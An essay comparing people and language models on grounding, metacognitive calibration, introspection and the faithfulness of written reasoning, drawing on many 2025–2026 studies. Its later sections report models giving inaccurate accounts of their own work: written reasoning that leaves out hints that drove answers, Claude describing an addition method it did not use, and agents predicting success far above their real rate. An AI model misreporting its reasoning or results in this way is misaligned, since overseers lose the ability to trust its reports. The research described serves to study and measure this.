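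In 2024 LeCun estimated that a large language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which a person would need well over 100,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the child's eyes send the brain roughly 20 megabytes a second. That adds up to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the model's text. LeCun concludes that most of what people know about the world comes from observing it.

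One reply is that bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, while text condenses what many people have found out. Another is that children blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn that pushing a table also moves the cup on it. LeCun could answer that touch provides a great deal of data too, but his argument would then be about having a body rather than about sight. The calculation compares only what children and models learn from, so finding out what they can do as a result requires testing them.

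One such test supports LeCun in part. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) discusses a study in which Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings concerned qualities that involve neither the senses nor movement, such as how emotional a word is. Others concerned how strongly people experience the thing through each sense or through movements of each part of the body. The models agreed with people most on the first group, less on the senses, and least on movement. Models also trained on images agreed with people better on the ratings related to vision.

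So images help with what they show, and the largest gap is in what people know from moving around. But *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improves models' ratings of other words. Models can therefore close at least part of the gap without a body. The ratings also measure what people say about their experience, so someone could rate "juggling" correctly without being able to juggle.

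*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) states that training on images had not closed the gap between symbols and the world in the systems documented by early 2026. Whether that is true depends on which gap is meant. John Searle denied that sensors could ever close it. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) reports Searle's view that adding cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese". But if a system with a camera can find a coconut whenever a person can, Searle's objection is about whether the system understands, and doesn't identify anything it fails to do.

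### Finding the plate and cooking the egg

A robot in a kitchen has to use several of the five connections at once. Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World*, say that people identify an object for someone else by naming its type or colour, pointing at it, saying where it is or what it is for (as in "the knife drawer"), or referring to something said earlier. In one set of instructions, three people who had watched the same video of a simulated kitchen identified a counter by the soap, the blue plate or the loaf of bread near it. Verbs are no easier to interpret, because "cook the potato" doesn't specify how to cook it and "cook dinner" specifies almost nothing.

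Lindes and Skiker propose a robot that uses a language model to simplify what people say, and they tried that step with ChatGPT. It turned long descriptions into short commands such as "Pick up knife from table". When they told it that "make right" was unclear, it replaced the phrase with two simpler commands. The model could handle much of the language, but the robot would still have to find the knife, grip it and notice if it slips. SayCan, the robot that fetches a sponge, divides the work in a similar way.

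A robot controlled by a language model can fail at a kitchen task for several reasons. The model may have misread the instruction, the camera may have missed a knife behind the toaster, or the hand may be too clumsy to hold it. Only the first would be a fault in the language model. To compare such a robot with people, researchers would have to give both the same spoken requests in a kitchen that neither had seen, and count how many each completed. They could also let a person control the robot's arm while seeing through its cameras. If the person succeeded where the language model failed, the arm and cameras did not cause the failure.

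### What remains of the difference

Sensory and motor skill is the only one of the five connections that people clearly have and a text-only model lacks. The model has no sensors or motors, so a more capable text-only model would lack the skill too. But many current systems accept images, and some control robots. For them the question is how well they see and handle things, which varies by system.

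The skill is also a poor candidate for what Paul meant by "think". Someone who is completely paralysed can't pick up a coconut, and someone blind from birth can't see one, but nobody concludes that they don't think. Paul would do better to require some contact with things through at least one sense, which nearly everyone has: *as of December 2026, nearly all adults, including those blind from birth, can use their own senses to pick out many of the things they talk about and to check what others say about them; a language model that receives only text can do neither, however much it has learned about those things from what people write.*

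## Monitoring one's own knowledge and reasoning

People can judge how sure they are of a fact even when they can't check it with their own senses. Restating his claim that models cannot reason, Paul complained that they don't know when they are wrong and don't monitor what they are doing. Psychologists call this ability metacognition, and Burnell and colleagues made it one of their ten faculties. *AwarenessBench* found that the best models of 2026 were worse at metacognition than people, but a single score can't show what the models do badly, because metacognition includes several abilities that don't always go together.

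In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. Marta and Paul can test the chatbot without one. Suppose it answers ten of Marta's questions about wedding venues and estimates how likely each answer is to be right. She can check whether its confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. She can also see whether it checks its answer, asks her or declines to answer when its confidence is low. She can then test whether it can correctly report anything about its own workings that Paul couldn't have told her after reading everything it had written.

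### Confidence that matches and confidence that sorts

Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is the easiest of these to compute. If the chatbot states 90 per cent confidence in each of its ten answers and seven are right, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. If it had said 70 per cent each time, the gap would be zero, but Marta still couldn't tell from its confidence which three answers to distrust.

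Discrimination is the tendency to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Researchers measure it by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Assigning confidence at random scores 0.5 on average, and always giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones scores 1. Many studies instead report the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability that an answer is right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

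| Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | Average confidence minus accuracy | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 93% | 83% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A chatbot that always says 70 per cent has the same Brier score as one that says 93 or 83, but the first doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers, while the second is badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that a user will misread a badly calibrated score but will learn nothing from one that doesn't discriminate. Marta could learn from experience that 83 means "probably wrong", but a constant 70 wouldn't help her tell which answers were right.

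ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated how many open mathematical problems it could solve. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had the model list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks on them. After the researchers removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear answer, 87 remained. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by giving every problem a 50 per cent chance.

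Yet its discrimination was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems that it had rated at 75 per cent or more, and five of the other 70, so a mathematician would have done well to start with the problems it rated highest. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes. Khaitan and colleagues did not ask mathematicians for forecasts, though they remark that mathematicians also judge their chances of solving a problem badly and can spend years on one.

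### The same questions for models and people

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models with one volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions were about things that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each had a Brier score of 0.103, and the volunteer had 0.105. Five models did worse than they would have by guessing every answer and always stating 25 per cent confidence. But one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, can't represent people in general.

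*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, using much older chatbots. In it, 502 Americans, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted the results of American football games and then estimated how many of their predictions would come true. People's estimates were off by 15.7 percentage points on average, ChatGPT's by 9.4 and Bard's by 11.2, though the difference between Bard and people could have been due to chance. Across all five of the paper's studies, which also covered Pictionary and factual questions, people and chatbots judged their own performance about equally well. But people adjusted their confidence after seeing how a task had gone, which the chatbots did not do consistently.

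Newer models differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 per cent or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98 per cent, but about 82 per cent of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same test and mildly overconfident on a harder version that buried the evidence.

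How researchers ask the question also affects the result. In one study described in Liu and colleagues' survey, more than 75 per cent of the ratings that models gave on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on just three values, and the ratings became more informative on a scale of 0 to 20. The measures used to compare models can also be misleading. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) originally ranked models by how efficiently their confidence used the available information, but its July revision dropped the ranking because the measure assumes questions with only two possible answers.

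People are also overconfident in most fields, and these studies give no evidence that people are generally better calibrated than the best models. People's clearest advantage is in learning from a task they have just done, but the chatbots in that comparison are now several generations old.

### Acting on doubt

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models use their estimates of success to make decisions. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A success earned a dollar and a failure cost one, and the tasks were chosen so that the model had an even chance of being able to complete each one. A model that took every contract would break even on average, while one that took only those it could complete would accept about half and average 50 cents per offer.

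Barkan and colleagues offered language models contracts for tasks, and all the models overestimated their chances of success. Their decisions were sensible given those estimates, so the fault lay in the estimates. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as failures accumulated in its context, and it earned almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, which raised its profits, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. People also take on work that they can't finish, but the study did not offer them the contracts for comparison.

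Agents can also overrate finished work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that a Gemini model predicted success for 77 per cent of tasks when the true rate was 22 per cent. Asking the agent to look for bugs, rather than whether the work was correct, tended to give the best calibration. A developer can build that instruction into the program that runs the agent, so this is more a weakness of the model than of the system.

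Models may also produce useful evidence about whether they will succeed and then fail to use it. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six tests, and then had them try. On three of the tests, a model's own "yes" or "no" predicted its success less well than a simple classifier that used surface features of what the model wrote while deciding. Huang and colleagues had found similarly unused information inside networks answering questions about planning.

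### Knowing more than an outsider

None of these abilities requires introspection. A teacher can often predict which questions a pupil will miss, and a model could likewise estimate its own chances from how hard a question looks. Moran and Whiting tested whether models do this by comparing pairs of them. When one model predicted that it could answer a question and another predicted that it couldn't, the first should have done better on that question if each was reporting on itself. After allowing for differences in overall accuracy, the researchers found almost no such tendency. Claude's judgments about itself matched Gemini's performance about as well as its own.

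On factual questions, the models seemed to rank difficulty in the same way and to differ mainly in how hard a question had to be before they switched from "yes" to "no". In mathematics, reasoning models were solving the problem before saying whether they could, which had made the subject look like an exception.

This likeness may simply arise because leading models train on much of the same text, and so probably know and lack many of the same things. Two people have lived different lives, so Paul is a better judge than Marta of whether he remembers his grandmother's phone number, but his advantage might be much smaller on facts they both learned at school. Moran and Whiting did not ask people the same questions.

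Other researchers have found that models do have an advantage in describing themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses an experiment in which Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether their answer to a prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own internal activity also did so better than other models trained to explain it, even when the other models were more capable.

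In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices using random weights for factors such as a flat's size and price. When asked about its preferences, the model reported weights that had a correlation of 0.54 with those guiding its choices, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Because the weights were random, the model could not have inferred them from general knowledge.

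Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept results like these but caution against reading too much into them. A model may predict its own decisions by running through the imagined case, much as a person imagines a job offer to find out whether they would take it. It may also repeat a fact about its preferences that it stored during training, without observing its own decisions.

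Some studies have found that models have no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to say whether a given change to a prompt would change their response. The training improved the models' predictions, but another model with the same training predicted the first model's behaviour just as well.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. A model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature, and other models judged it from the same prompt and sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judged their own temperature no better than that of others. The test may be unfair, because temperature takes effect only after the network has produced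 its probabilities, so no internal state reflects it and the model has only the sentence that the others can also see. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access, its term for this kind of inside knowledge, is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

### Noticing an inserted concept

A more direct way to test whether a report depends on an internal state is to change the state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal activity when asking it to talk about a word such as "dust", subtracted its average activity for other words, and kept the difference as a pattern for that concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might insert a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one. On some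 trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the network's activity while the model answered.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it had written the word for the inserted concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did this about 20 per cent of the time when the concept was inserted at the most effective strength and position in the network. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, none of the commercial models raised a false alarm. Inserting concepts also did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, where the inserted concept was the ocean, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the prompt did not mention insertions and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it appeared to notice the insertion in two of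 50 trials.

Lindsey sets four conditions for calling such a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would produce a different report. That dependence must not run through text the model has already written, since anyone could read that. Finally, the report must come from an internal record that the state is present. An inserted concept might make the model output the word for it without such a record, just as a person with a tune in their head may hum it without noticing. The experiment gives only indirect evidence that models meet this fourth condition.

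*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the mechanism in Gemma 3, an open model, where parts of the network that respond to a disturbance suppress other parts that otherwise produce the answer "no". The version of Gemma trained only on prediction produced reports of a disturbance in 42 per cent of trials with nothing inserted, about as often as when a concept was inserted, so the ability came from later training.

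Later training may also hide some of the ability, because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that another model's detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent when researchers simply had it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Lindsey's 20 per cent may therefore understate what the networks can detect.

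It may also overstate what models can identify. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models often detect an insertion but name the wrong concept, frequently apples. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some subject, but did not alter its internal activity. Two open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported insertions in these trials too. Even when they could choose between a manipulated prompt and a manipulated network, they could not reliably identify which had occurred. They may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues could not run this check on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can intervene in their networks.

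### Written reasons that leave out the cause

The working a model writes out is output like any other text, and not necessarily a record of how the model reached its answer. As the model writes each token, information from the whole context passes through the network, and some of it can influence the answer without appearing in the words. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes the visible text as a rendering of this flow that may omit or distort parts of it.

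Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway in the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the textbook method of adding the ones and carrying a 1.

Researchers measure how often a model's written reasons leave out a cause by giving it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours one option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and an accurate explanation would mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a later study in which a classifier examined the network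 before it had written any reasoning. The classifier's predictions of whether the network would use the hint were as accurate as those of a language model that read the full reasoning.

The cause of a model's mistake can be hard to guess. Karvonen and colleagues describe a short program for picking random numbers that Gemma 3 misread. The program returned values from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts the model gave the range as 2 to 9. After the researchers renamed the program's settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The names had misled it, which the researchers learned by running the model again rather than by asking it.

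An answer can still depend on the written reasoning, which lets a network solve problems that it can't solve in a single step. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers test for this by cutting the reasoning short or adding a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. It also cites a study in which reasoning models disclosed hints substantially more often than other models, though the study used only hints that appealed to a user's opinion.

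### Stockings and swapped photographs

People also explain their choices without mentioning what caused them. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked shoppers which was the best. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and almost all denied that position could have affected them.

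They also discussed an older experiment that closely resembles the tests with hints. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it swinging, and many of them soon solved the problem. Fewer than a third of those who did said the swinging cord had helped them.

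In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

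Lindsey replaced Claude Opus 4.1's reply with the unrelated word "bread". When asked, the model said the word had been an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have compared the word with a trace of what it had been about to say, so a false trace could make its answer wrong.

In some of their experiments, Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess what would influence the participants. The guesses resembled the participants' own accounts, so the psychologists concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories of why anyone would behave that way. Moran and Whiting similarly found that a model's self-assessments fit other models as well as they fit the model itself. In another study that Liu and colleagues describe, GPT-5 was about as good as people at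 reporting how much weight it had given to different considerations, which GPT-4o had been unable to do.

People and models both often make up explanations for what they did, so Paul can't claim that only models do this. Nobody concludes from the shoppers' made-up explanations that they weren't reasoning.

The human cases narrow the difference between people and models but do not remove it. Nisbett and Wilson distinguished the process that leads to a choice from the contents of a person's mind, such as sensations and plans, and accepted that people know more about these contents than observers do. Paul can report that he has been worrying about the caterer all morning, even if nothing he said or did showed it. An inserted concept is roughly this kind of content, and the Claude models usually failed to report it.

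That comparison is not an equal one, because no one can insert a concept into a person's brain in the same way. The closest case may be the patients of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. When he made their hands move by stimulating their brains, they told him that he had done it, not they. The Claude models are also from 2025, and newer ones may do better. With those limits, the most defensible statement is: *as of December 2026, adults can be expected to report much of what they are attending to, feeling or planning, including things that an observer could not infer from their behaviour; language models have shown comparable access to their own states only on some tasks and unreliably, and the best models in Anthropic's 2025 experiment noticed and named an inserted concept on about 20 per cent of trials.*
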